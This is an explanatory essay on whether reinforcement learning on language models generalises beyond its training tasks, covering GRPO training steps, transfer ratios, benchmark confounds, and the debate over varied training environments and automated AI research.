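# Does reinforcement learning on language models generalise across tasks, and what does this mean for automated AI research?

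## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and how transfer is measured

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, its attempts receive scores, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, apply RL mostly to tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Researchers disagree about how much this training improves a model at other tasks. Zhang and Khattab (2026) warn in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* that if the gains stay close to the training tasks, every new domain will need its own investment in training data. If the gains spread, training on checkable tasks might produce a model that can do an AI researcher's work, much of which no program can check.

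### The three stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This gives it broad knowledge, but it does not yet answer questions reliably. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate example answers, which today include long worked chains of reasoning. In the next stage, RL, the model produces its own attempts and receives only a score, without being shown a good answer.

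The balance between these stages has shifted quickly. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reproduces estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for the combined computing power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pretraining fell from 67 percent of the total in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026, while RL and other training after pretraining rose from 5 to 55 percent. Individual models show the same change. For R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, RL took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Reflection AI's Beam, of October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many. (GPU-hours flatter RL a little, since the chips spend much of that time generating attempts, which uses them less fully than pretraining does.)

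### One training step

RL requires an environment in which the model can act. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions available to the model plus the surroundings that determine their effects, such as files, tools or a simulated website. A task adds an instruction and a verifier, which is a program, rubric or second model that scores the result. One typical environment is a software repository with a failing test, where the task is to fix the bug and the verifier runs the tests. Another is a copy of a holiday-rental site, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

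*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out one step of such training in full. The algorithm draws 32 questions, and the model makes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each. The verifier compares a maths answer with the known one, or runs submitted code against test cases. It also gives a reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Then comes the part that decides what the model learns. Each rollout's score counts only relative to the other rollouts of the same question:

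A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, a model might attempt one task eight times and succeed twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets a score of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the failed ones, by amounts that depend on these scores. It also limits the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Every token in a rollout gets the same score, so a mistake that the model later corrected gets as much credit as the correction.

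A success receives a larger A when fewer attempts in its group succeed. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, it would have received +2.65; if seven had succeeded, each of them would have received +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every A is zero. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so practical versions of the formula, such as the one in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The model learns nothing from such a group, which, as *RePO* (2025) points out, is a particular problem with tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

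Environment builders choose tasks with this in mind. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent. So RL works directly only on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and only on behaviour the model already sometimes produces. Any improvement outside that range has to come from transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not part of the training, caused by training on others. Researchers separately dispute whether RL adds skills or only makes existing ones more reliable, and they argue largely in terms of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

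### Four distances of transfer

The formula refers only to the task being trained on, but hardly anyone trains a model on competition maths for its own sake. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that every paper proposing an RL algorithm makes at least an implicit claim about generalisation. Results on Atari games or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, matter only because they are expected to carry over to some problem not yet specified, which Vinitsky calls the "hidden challenge problem". Computer vision's standard image collection was interesting in itself and resembled the other problems people wanted to solve, but RL has no agreed target of that kind. Readers therefore cannot judge from a benchmark gain how an algorithm will do on the next problem, and they stay with variants of PPO, an algorithm from around 2016, because it has already worked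 in games, robotics and language models.

Vinitsky's argument is about algorithms, but it applies equally well to trained models. A higher score on tests that resemble the training tasks is weak evidence that a model will do better at the job its developer wants it to do, and the evidence gets weaker the more that job differs from the training tasks. The least demanding test uses new tasks of exactly the kind used in training, which barely counts as transfer. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* offers mathematical guarantees for this case. Good results there are little evidence of success on tasks that differ more from training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) found that RL methods with strong benchmark scores still struggled when the difficulty or the mix of problems changed.

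Suppose that RL has trained a model to fix small bugs in Python repositories. Its gains could reach four distances:

- Harder tasks in the same environment, such as bugs that run through twenty files.
- A new environment, with tools and surroundings absent from training, such as a spreadsheet program or a booking site.
- A new subject, such as law or medicine, where the facts and the style of reasoning both differ.
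- Work that no verifier can score, such as deciding which of five research projects deserves the next month.

A model can do well on tasks close to its training and badly on tasks further from it. DeepSeek first trained a version of R1 with RL alone, on maths, code and logic. Its score on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but it remained limited at writing and open-ended question answering, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the narrow focus of the training. To fix this, the company added supervised fine-tuning on other material and a further round of RL that combined rule-based rewards with a reward model trained on preferences between answers.

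### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on trained tasks, measured on the same scale. If training raises scores on trained tasks from 40 to 60 percent and on untrained tasks from 30 to 34 percent, the ratio is 4 / 20, or 0.2. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model whose RL training was only on maths. The model gained 5.1 points on maths and 1.7 on everything else, a ratio of one third.

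Gains on different tests are hard to put on the same scale, because the same gain in percentage points can be a larger or smaller improvement depending on the starting score. Going from 30 to 34 percent removes about 6 percent of a model's errors, while going from 90 to 94 percent removes 40 percent of them. Hu and colleagues therefore report an odds ratio beside the raw points, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If gains are measured in the logarithm of the odds, the ratio in the worked example is 0.23. It would be 0.68 if the untrained tasks had gone from 90 to 94 percent instead of from 30 to 34.

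Dividing each gain by the starting score does not solve the problem. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a Transferability Index, which is closely related to the transfer ratio. It expresses each test's gain as a fraction of the base model's score, averages these fractions within each group of tests, and divides the average for other subjects by the average for maths. In the paper's main experiment, RL on maths problems raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ACPBench, a planning test, from 10.7 to 65.4 percent. This was a relative gain of 511 percent, compared with 7 to 37 percent on the three other reasoning tests outside maths. The paper's formula gives an index of about 84 with ACPBench and about 15 without it. (The paper prints 79.6, which is the result of using gains in percentage points instead; without ACPBench,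 that method gives 36.) Two versions of the model that learned by imitation also ended near 69 percent on ACPBench. The similar jumps in all three versions suggest that the base model was failing at something simpler than planning, perhaps at giving an answer the scoring program could read.

A small denominator distorts the index just as much. One of those imitation-trained models has an index of 741.5, far above the RL model's, mainly because it had barely improved at maths. A ratio is of little use without the two gains and their starting scores.

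### What can fake or hide transfer

Scores can be misleading even on a well-chosen scale, and the best-known reason is that test questions leak into training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates this from a milder problem, in which the model has not seen the test items but has seen thousands of others of the same type. A model may need to reason to solve its fourth school maths problem, but it can solve its 10,001st by pattern completion. Outright leaks are easy to find in the Qwen models, which much open RL research uses. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a common maths test, could reconstruct the rest more than half the time. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the same model 80 percent of each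 question. It reached the right answer on 58 percent of MATH-500 and on none of the newer AIME 2025. AIME is a harder exam, so some of that drop would occur without any leak, but a Llama model managed only 2.8 percent on MATH-500 under the same conditions.

Leaks matter especially for RL because training can make a model produce a partly memorised answer more often. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that on problems free of leaks, correct rewards produced lasting gains, while random and incorrect rewards did not. A rise in a benchmark score under random rewards therefore reflects something besides new skill.

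Answer format is another problem, and possibly a bigger one in small models. Most scoring programs search for the answer in a particular place, often a typeset box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four 7-billion-parameter models that had received RL on maths with their base models. It scored the same stored outputs twice, first with public scoring programs and then with one that accepts an answer stated anywhere. On multiple-choice tests outside maths, the average gain from RL shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0 under the second method, because the base models had been writing "The correct answer is B" in plain text, which several of the public programs did not detect. Format can also hide a gain. Where two programs reported a rise of 30.6 points, a third, which searches for a line beginning "Answer:", reported a fall of 1.8 on the same outputs.

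This should not count too heavily against RL in general. On the one larger pair that Lyu could assess, with 32 billion parameters, format explained about 2 percent of the gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model changed its formatting first and improved its reasoning later. Over 2,000 further steps, its accuracy under lenient marking, which ignores format, rose from 30 to 41 percent. *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write practical instructions, controlled for format differently, by applying the same recipe to earlier and later pretraining checkpoints. The researchers reasoned that a mere change of format should be about as easy to teach to a weak checkpoint as to a strong one. The gains from RL were substantially larger at the later checkpoints, which is evidence against format as the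 explanation.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, go further and give every model, including base models, a short course of RL on the test's own questions before comparing them. Each model learns the format from one labelled example, then is rewarded for matching the majority answer among its own attempts. On maths tests, fine-tuned models had led their base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead nearly vanished after the short course of RL. Wang and Heckel interpret the lead as familiarity with the task rather than reasoning ability. A more cautious interpretation is that a little practice on the test gives most of the improvement that the longer training gave. The result doesn't show how much the longer training would help on a task that no model has practised.

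Gains that come with longer answers are harder to classify as transfer. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length at step 8,200 of its training run, the model's scores and answer length jumped together. If a habit of thinking for longer carries over to law or medicine, that is real transfer. But if the base model stops early or runs into a token limit, the comparison mixes skill with the amount of computation, so Tu and colleagues ask for equal sampling budgets on both sides. Long answers can also make a model score below its ability. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning for too long was the main cause of failure on easy tests, accounting for 76 percent of failures on GSM8K.

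Any study should also check for two smaller effects. The first is that training for reasoning, with or without RL, makes models more likely to answer. Tu and colleagues report a test of factual questions in which a 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, a version with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning left 76, and a version with RL left 63. Accuracy on the questions they all attempted stayed at about 17 percent. The second effect is noise. AIME has 30 problems a year, and the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points, which could account for the four-point gain in the example above.

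All of these checks require knowing which tasks were in the training, and for most models only the developer knows. Hu and colleagues started from 466 models on a public repository, confirmed that 31 had received RL of the relevant kind, and kept 12 that met their conditions, including published training data. They added one more model, and larger versions where these existed, for a total of 18. Many of these models had trained on a mixture of subjects, so the researchers also trained three models themselves, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain.

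Outsiders cannot measure transfer this way in the leading models. Lambert estimates that current RL runs use about a million environments. Barber and Denain describe a largely secret trade in these environments, and say that labs build some in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. If a leading model gets better at filing expense reports, the improvement may have transferred from coding practice, or the lab may have bought a few hundred expense-report tasks to train it on. The evidence on transfer in the strongest models is therefore uncontrolled, and most of the controlled evidence comes from small open models.

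## The view that gains stay close to the training tasks

Some researchers and writers think that RL mostly improves a model at the tasks it practises and at close variants of them. On this view, a leading model looks general only because its developer has trained it on so many tasks, and it does badly on tasks unlike those. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) compares two children of equal aptitude who sit the same exam. One grew up in the jungle, and the other's parents have drilled it for the exam since birth. The drilled child does far better, even on questions it has never seen. Millidge likens the first child to Llama 2, a Meta model trained mostly on unselected web pages, and the second to Alibaba's later Qwen3, which has nearly the same design but was trained on huge amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions.

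That comparison covers all kinds of training data. For RL, Millidge's examples are pixel-perfect copies of shopping and travel websites, and questions with worked answers that companies pay doctors and PhDs to write. Millidge calls this a return to expert systems, an earlier kind of AI whose builders wrote specialists' rules into a program by hand. Millidge argues that if the best models still need so much help, they probably lack the core learning ability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly any intellectual job, would need. Covering every human skill this way would also be slow and extremely expensive. This is a judgement from experience in the field, without detailed evidence, and it moved Millidge's own forecasts only slightly towards later dates.

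### Models learn less from practice than people do

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He was puzzled that models were passing very hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He gave the example of a coding model that is asked to fix a bug. It might introduce a second bug and, when told about the second, bring back the first.

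Sutskever considered two explanations. One is that RL makes models too single-minded, and the other concerns how companies choose training tasks. In pretraining, developers didn't have to choose because they used all the text they could get. For RL, a team has to decide which environments to build, and since it wants good scores on release day, it takes ideas from the tests. This would do little harm if models generalised well, but if they generalise badly, test scores rise much faster than usefulness at work.

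Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. After such thorough preparation, a model's competition score is a poor guide to its ability on other tasks.

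Patel asked what the second student had done before those 100 hours. Sutskever said only that some people have "it", so the analogy identifies a missing quality without describing it. Patel also suggested that pretraining might already give a model its 10,000 hours. Sutskever replied that pretraining's main strengths are that there is so much data and that nobody has to select it, and that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on what it read.

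Sutskever accepts that people seem to learn tasks involving sight and movement quickly because evolution has prepared them. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but could already recognise cars at the age of five. However, maths and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people learn those well too. Sutskever concludes that people may "have just better machine learning, period".

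Part of the advantage may be a robust internal sense of how things are going, which RL researchers call a value function. A learner driver notices a bad turn at once, whereas in the RL training described above, the model gets one score at the end of a rollout, and that score is applied to every token. But Sutskever thinks adding a value function would mainly make training faster, and that poor generalisation is a more fundamental problem.

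Learning slowly and transferring badly are different faults, though, and Sutskever's examples do not fully separate them. A model that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person might still apply the skill to new tasks afterwards, and a developer with enough computing power could accept the slow learning. Sutskever's claim also covers only present methods. People are proof that better learning is possible, and Sutskever has ideas about how to achieve it but would not discuss them in public.

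### What the companies' purchases imply

A week later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew a similar conclusion from AI companies' purchases of environments that teach a model to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, as new employees do without first rehearsing every program they might ever need. If models will not soon learn this way, Patel argued, AGI is not close.

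The best example for this argument comes from a biologist whom Patel met at a dinner. Part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and a separate training pipeline for every such task would not be worth building. Most jobs contain many small tasks of this kind, which change from day to day, and human workers are valuable because they can learn them from a short explanation.

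Patel thinks robotics also lacks a learner as good as a person. The hardware is good enough, since people quickly learn to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. Without such a learner, companies have to collect data on folding laundry in a thousand different homes.

Patel considered two replies. The first was that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it at every company. Patel granted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but argued that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one firm. The second was that RL only needs to produce a superhuman AI researcher, millions of copies of which could then discover how to learn from experience. Patel called this "super implausible" because people have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the automated researchers would lack even a child's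 basic learning abilities. Patel added that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. Since companies were paying for such skills anyway, Patel inferred that they expected models to keep generalising poorly.

This inference from spending is weaker than the macrophage example. A company that needs to keep its customers has good reason to sell a model that makes decent slides this year, even if it expects a far better learner in three years. Its purchases show that current models do not transfer well enough to make the environments a waste of money, but much less about what the company expects later. The either/or is also too strict, as other parts of the same essay suggest. Patel expected learning on the job to arrive gradually, with some progress in 2026 and human-level ability perhaps five to ten years after that. During those years,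 a model could learn a little on the job and still benefit a lot from prepared practice.

### One patch at a time

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends the argument to a world in which AI already does all AI research. Reed expects benchmark scores to rise there, but the gains not to carry over outside the laboratory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Many forecasters instead expect AI to surpass people at everything soon after AI research is automated.

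Reed starts from the premise that models get good at what they have a chance to practise. This would explain why a model could outscore law graduates on the bar exam while remaining far from able to work as a lawyer. It also fits how Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, describes its work. An engineer there spends about a week on a single failure observed in a leading model, which Reed describes as building superintelligence "one patch at a time". If uneven ability comes from uneven training data, automating AI research gives no reason to expect the unevenness to end.

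Reed argues that the usual answer, that automated researchers would invent methods that need far less data, fails for most tasks because the relevant data does not exist. Even a learner a thousand times more efficient would have nothing to learn from. The web is full of advice on running a company but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it, so training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because programmers put the work itself online. Reed writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive records how start-ups negotiate their second big round of funding.

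Reed doubts that the automated researchers could simulate the missing practice, partly because they could not tell a good simulation from a bad one for a task they do not yet understand. Reed also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers will pay for depends on preferences that become known only when millions of people make choices, so no simulator can contain that information in advance. As an everyday example, Reed prepares for weeks to play Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and finds the plan useless about five minutes in. The data would therefore have to come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

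This argument depends on the premise that a model needs practice at a specific task to do it well. People close their first funding round using skills from other work. A model that transferred skills well could do the same, and the lack of recorded negotiations would then matter much less. Reed concedes that RL may generalise better than the patching story implies, but would have expected AI companies to show this by now. The lack of such a demonstration is some evidence against better generalisation, though companies that keep their training tasks secret cannot easily prove transfer to outsiders.

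Sutskever hopes that a better way of learning would help, but Reed thinks that researchers shut in a datacentre could not even judge which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Their views are closer on what happens next, since Sutskever compares a future superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who would still have to go out and learn each job.

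### A gap that outlasts every benchmark

In September 2026 Patel asked three AI researchers to suppose that 2036 arrives without superintelligence, and to name the most likely technical reason (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). The answer from Millidge, by then chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, amounts to the purest version of this view. In his scenario, AI becomes "extremely good at everything that people put into a benchmark" or an environment, but a gap between simulation and reality persists and blocks everything else. Observers have often expected a feat such as winning at chess or solving hard maths problems to change the world, and then seen a limited effect. That pattern continues in Millidge's scenario because AI never generalises well and nobody solves learning on the job.

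Millidge thinks this is unlikely and said that RL already produces some generalisation in practice. This opinion matters because Millidge trains models for a living and had given Patel part of the December argument.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that this would be the most likely reason. Inside a company, he said, each new model might amaze people and then begin to seem stupid after a month of use. It has caught up with people in some areas, but the areas where its judgement is still poor, or where it cannot check its own work, now limit what anyone can do with it. A model may write vastly more code than a person without making its user a hundred times as productive. Schulman said there may be more of these cycles to come than people expect. This version of the view allows for a good deal of transfer, as long as a few important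 weaknesses remain after each round.

### What Patel still believes

Patel has since changed position on automated AI research. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, introducing a 2026 debate with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Patel still expected a shortage of data from human experts to be a significant bottleneck. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most.

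In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel maintains the diagnosis of December 2025 that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Patel describes OpenAI's GPT-6 as "also narrow intelligence", able to solve famous open problems in mathematics but not to work as Patel's video editor. However, Patel no longer infers that such a model could not help to produce a better learner. Patel now argues that narrow skill at AI research is enough, because the resulting discoveries improve models in general.

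Others hold milder forms of the view. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, and finds it reasonable that much pretraining research will be automated in two to three years. But Lambert doubts that this will make models "dramatically different in nature", and allows that economically valuable superhuman skill may not extend beyond maths and coding. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the narrower point that signs of AI speeding up research inside AI companies do not show that automated researchers could master other fields, where they may have to wait for data from outside. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not settled on a position.

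### What would count for or against the view

If gains stay close to the training tasks, transfer ratios should be low and fall as tasks become less like those used in training. None of these writers gives a figure. As a hypothetical example, training that adds 20 points on the trained tasks might add 10 on harder tasks in the same environment but only 1 or 2 in a new environment, where the ratio would be 0.05 to 0.1. The ratio would also have to stay low as developers add more kinds of training, since small gains from hundreds of areas could add up to a large gain. Ratios near one half in unfamiliar environments would be strong evidence against the view.

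If gains stay close to the training tasks, companies should also have to keep spending on each new area. A good test is whether the hundredth area takes as many purpose-built tasks as the tenth did. If the number falls steeply, earlier training is carrying over to new areas. Total spending is a poor test, because even a model that transfers well might gain enough from practice with common tools to justify the cost. Lambert reports that researchers regard much of what they buy as "crap", while the leading companies still see a clear return on it.

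Finally, if this view is right, models should do badly at work unlike any of their training environments. The mathematical successes of 2026 are little evidence either way, because a program can check a proof and Millidge's scenario allows for complete success at such tasks. Better tests would be the biologist's slides, Patel's video editing, or Patel's proposed measure of general progress, which is how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. First attempts are the most informative, since a company can build environments for any test that becomes well known. The model also needs the same files, instructions and feedback that a new employee would get, because otherwise it may fail only for lack of information.

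## The view that training on many varied tasks gives general skill

Other researchers accept that RL has transferred poorly so far, but blame the narrowness of the training. Some of them work at Mechanize, the company that Reed uses as an example of patching. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, wrote on the company's website that models trained in a few specialised environments become brittle outside them. They expected this to change once developers trained models in thousands of varied environments, after which a model would adapt quickly to tasks it had never practised. (The company has a commercial interest in this forecast.)

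### The analogy with GPT-3

Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually pretrained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for one job. GPT-3 could attempt many jobs after reading a few examples in its prompt, and according to Barnett and colleagues it often beat models fine-tuned for those jobs. OpenAI achieved this by training a bigger model on more text, without fine-tuning it for each job. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the stage language models were at before GPT-3, and that RL on enough varied tasks could give models a general ability to act, as training on varied text gave them a general ability with language.

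Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar comparison with even earlier models. According to Summify, a site that summarises podcasts, Amodei told Patel in 2026 that models trained on narrow sets of text, such as fan fiction, did poorly on other kinds of writing, and that models began to generalise when trained on broad text from the web. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that when Patel questioned whether current models were general, Amodei replied that there was already plenty of generalisation.

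Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much training this would take. DeepSeek trained R1 on roughly 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. By comparison, writing GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take a person tens of thousands of years. R1's RL used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the essay estimated that a leading model's pretraining uses about a thousand times as many. Matching that amount in RL, with each task repeated as often as in R1's training, would require a thousand times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years of human work. The essay rounds this to 10,000 years, about the effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

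By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the leading companies seem to have reached this target for compute. Whether they have reached it for variety is harder to judge. Lambert's figure of about a million environments per run is not much higher than R1's 600,000 problems, so any large increase in variety must come from longer tasks and more kinds of task.

To get enough tasks, Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The web is full of software to copy, and a verifier can compare the two programs' behaviour. The tasks would reward careful reading, recovery from mistakes and persistence on work that might take a human months. But they all involve software, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that this training would produce competent managers, or agents that plan well outside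 narrow software domains. They expect that full automation of labour would need a further method. Their proposal therefore offers much less breadth than the analogy suggests.

The analogy has two other weaknesses. First, the web was already varied because millions of people had written about whatever interested them, whereas someone has to build each RL environment, or at least a program that generates environments. The resulting collection will over-represent tasks that a verifier can score. Second, specialised training returned after GPT-3. Developers no longer had to fine-tune a separate model for every job, but they later went back to preparing models for the jobs that customers cared about, which is the spending that Millidge and Patel consider so significant. Similarly, broad RL practice could give models a useful general base while companies still pay for practice in each important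 field.

### Learning the job on arrival

Greenblatt, who is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, described a mechanism by which broad practice might work in the August 2026 debate with Patel. Patel had asked how an AI could learn to run a company or a chip factory without data from people doing those jobs. Greenblatt's answer relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it reads and experiences during a task without any change to its parameters. It has four steps:

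1. Developers build a huge number of environments in which the model does not know at the start what is going on. It has to work out its situation and learn quickly from feedback. Its resources are limited, and a mistake can leave it worse off.
2. RL rewards the rollouts in which the model works this out soon enough to succeed.
3. Across enough such environments, the model acquires a general skill of picking up an unfamiliar situation.
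4. The developer puts the model to work at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. The model has never practised that job and has little stored knowledge of it, but it learns the job there, through what Greenblatt calls "some scaled-up version of in-context learning".

Greenblatt sees the beginnings of this in how models handle large, unfamiliar codebases. Greenblatt estimates that a current model can learn about as much of a codebase in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks, but that its understanding then levels off well short of that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2024 and 2025, could perhaps match only a day of human study. These estimates are impressions, and they concern a field in which models have had an enormous amount of practice. They are still relevant because they describe how much a model learns after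 it starts working with unfamiliar material.

Patel objected that very intelligent people are often ineffective in unfamiliar fields, and that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran, for example, would not know what to do. Greenblatt replied that the fairer comparison is someone who is good at learning new fields and has had time to practise and talk to experts. Greenblatt expected that person to do a pretty good job, because most fields are "fundamentally pretty shallow". The two disagree as much about what jobs require as about models. If Greenblatt is right, a fast learner can make up for missing experience in most fields within weeks. But if a field's important knowledge comes from years of seeing how decisions turn out, a model that learns quickly will still have to wait for those outcomes.

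Greenblatt also guessed that a random sample of the training environments for Mythos 5, a leading Anthropic model, would look very different from the ways people use it. The model still works well in practice, which Greenblatt attributes partly to transfer and partly to a small amount of training aimed at real use. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributes. If the realistic training accounts for most of this performance, the case is closer to the patching that Reed describes.

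Models have also improved at tasks that are hard to score, such as writing essays. Greenblatt finds it hard to name any such task at which models did not improve a great deal between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and Mythos 5. This is good evidence against the view that models improve only at tasks a verifier can check. It is weaker evidence that RL on checkable tasks caused the improvement, because developers also improved pretraining in that period and, as Greenblatt says, can do some training on essays directly. Another reason for caution is that the version of R1 trained with RL alone remained limited as a writer.

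Greenblatt forecasts that models will be far better in some fields than in others, and that transfer from small research exercises to real AI research will be "pretty good, but not amazing".

### Escape velocity

A commenter on Millidge's essay sees the companies' spending, which Millidge and Patel treat as a sign of weakness, as a reason to expect rapid progress. AI companies find a valuable skill that their models lack, build environments for it and include them in the next training run. The commenter argues that this process could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if skills don't transfer between tasks. If there is some transfer, there might be "a sort of 'escape velocity' effect", in which models that are large enough and have trained on enough varied tasks need less additional training for each new one, until they can learn a task from a few examples, as people do.

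A model may need fewer purpose-built tasks for each new area of work and still not reach escape velocity. Suppose the first area needs 10,000 tasks and each later area needs 10 percent fewer than the one before. By about the 90th area, the requirement falls below one task, and the total for any number of areas never exceeds 100,000. If the requirement instead stops falling at 2,000, because every area has some facts and habits of its own, a thousand areas need about two million tasks. The two cases are identical for the first dozen areas, so an early fall in the number of tasks needed cannot show whether a model will reach escape velocity.

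As an example of transfer, the commenter said that Anthropic's Claude kept getting better at Pokémon, apparently without having trained on it. According to the Twitch broadcast of its games, Claude had never trained on any Pokémon game. It may still have trained on other video games, and a single well-known test is weak evidence about the hundredth area of work. The commenter gave the hypothesis "substantial weight" without settling on it, and asked for numbers. Another participant in the discussion objected that a project is more than a bundle of tasks. A model might therefore learn each part of a manager's job with little training and still be unable to do the job.

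### Why breadth might teach a way of learning

Greenblatt's mechanism and escape velocity both depend on the claim that varied practice teaches a model how to learn. Such practice might instead just teach it more individual skills. A toy example shows when each outcome is likely.

Suppose a model has five presses to open a door with five buttons, only one of which works. If the third button always works, RL will teach the model to press the third button. With a thousand labelled doors, each with its own fixed working button, a large model can memorise a thousand answers, but these won't help it open a new door. If the working button is instead chosen at random at the start of each rollout, memorised answers don't help even on the training doors. Pressing at random opens the door within five presses about 67 percent of the time, while remembering which buttons have failed and trying the others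 always opens it. RL will therefore reinforce keeping track of failed buttons, which also works on new doors.

The model needs feedback during the attempt. If it had only one press, every strategy would succeed one time in five, and RL would have nothing useful to reinforce. A training set can therefore contain thousands of environments and still teach only a list of solutions, if the model can memorise the solutions or has no chance to use what it discovers. Greenblatt's conditions are designed to prevent this, but Mechanize's count of human years does not distinguish practice that teaches a list from practice that teaches the model to discover and use information. In replication training, for example, the specification gives the model much of what it needs at the start.

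Some researchers now deliberately build these conditions into training, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) has a model play several episodes of the same game in one rollout, so that it can use early episodes to do better in later ones. The researchers train the model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and test it on others, such as Mastermind and a maze. They chose games different enough that a fixed strategy from one is ineffective in another.

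Ordinary RL does not reliably teach agents to learn from experience. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained with it often struggle on tasks that require exploration, and adapt inefficiently from trial and error. The paper's own method rewards results across several episodes and has the agent reflect on feedback between them. Agents trained this way did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a learned way of reflecting on experience also carried over to types of task not seen in training. It is therefore plausible that training on varied tasks teaches agents how to learn, provided that the environments require learning and reward it.

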